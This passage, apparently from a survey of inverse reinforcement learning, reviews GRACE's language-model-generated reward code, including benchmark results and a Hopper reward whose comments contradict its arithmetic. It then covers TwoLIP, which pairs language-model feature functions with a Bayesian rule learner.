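| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors in order | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door at a given location | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Many tasks with one reward function | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

Agents trained on GRACE's reward can outperform agents trained on the true reward because the true reward arrives only on success, while GRACE's generated code often gives partial credit for progress toward it.

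The researchers invented the matching-door task and two others so that the language model could not have seen a solution in public code. On the other two, agents trained on the true reward also failed almost every time, so those tasks are of little use for judging the learned rewards. On the matching-door task, GRACE's reward separated expert states from the others perfectly, as it did on every BabyAI task, but agents trained on it succeeded less than half as often as those trained on the true reward. The code may have rewarded the wrong thing or given the agents too little guidance.

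There is clearer evidence of wrong goals elsewhere. In the task with two doors, the model often proposed code that ignored the order of opening. In a task of moving two balls to particular rooms, its code sometimes rewarded picking them up and dropping them anywhere. The researchers say that one suitable negative example easily fixes such errors, which is probably true once somebody has noticed them.

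Among the walking robots, GRACE scored 2,143 on the one-legged Hopper, close to the 2,212 reached with the true reward. On Humanoid it scored at most 5,921, while GAIL with 200 recordings scored 6,521. This contradicts the researchers' statement that GRACE matches or beats the other methods on every task. They suggest that the language model has trouble reasoning about Humanoid's long lists of numbers. Finding a reward for one of these robots took about 2,000 calls to the model.

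The researchers call the code inherently interpretable, but they report no test with readers, and their printed Hopper reward shows why one would be useful. Its comments describe a "strong bonus" when either of the first two state variables is negative, because negative values are typical of the expert. But the code adds 2 × min(0, x), which is a penalty when x is negative, and a later line subtracts another 0.5 for each unit below zero. Together with the penalty for positive values, these lines give −2.5 at x = −1 and −2 at x = +1. This part of the reward is therefore lower for the values that the comments associate with the expert, so a reader who trusted the comments would understand it backwards.

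Anyone can check this by running the function on two numbers. One can also test a neural network on chosen inputs, but with code the reader can see which inputs to try. The reader still needs to know what the variables mean, which the Hopper code doesn't explain, and longer programs take more time to check. The printed reward for setting a phone timer runs to about 220 lines. Much of it extracts the time from the screen, and the reward itself is fairly simple: 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for entering the first digits correctly, and 100 for the exact time.

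### Features from a language model, rules from a Bayesian learner

*What to Represent, How to Act* (2026), an anonymous paper under review, presents TwoLIP, which combines a language model with a learner closer to BNP-FIRL. The language model writes short yes/no functions about a state and a possible action, such as one that checks whether a chess queen has a clear line to a square. A Bayesian learner that favors simple rules then searches for a logical rule that accepts the expert's actions and rejects the alternatives.

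TwoLIP can also detect when its list of features is inadequate. If an accepted and a rejected action have the same value for every feature, no rule can separate them, so the method shows the pair to the language model and asks for a feature that separates them. Choi and Kim had relied on an expert to supply every relevant indicator. TwoLIP's test would be harder to use for rewards, because two states with identical features can have the same reward and still call for different actions, depending on which states are nearby.

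In tests on five grid games with at most ten demonstrations each, TwoLIP solved more new instances than a neural network that imitated the moves or a language model that wrote the whole policy. It often came close to a similar learner with hand-designed features. A printed rule for a checkmate puzzle joins four conjunctions with OR, so a reader can accept an action as soon as one conjunction is true, without adding any numbers. However, the method chooses moves by a weighted vote among several such rules.

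TwoLIP, however, learns a policy rather than a reward. Its checkmate rule specifies which moves to make, but not that checkmate is the goal. If the rules for moving the queen changed, an agent with a reward for checkmate could plan new moves, while the learned rule would still select squares that the queen might no longer be able to reach.
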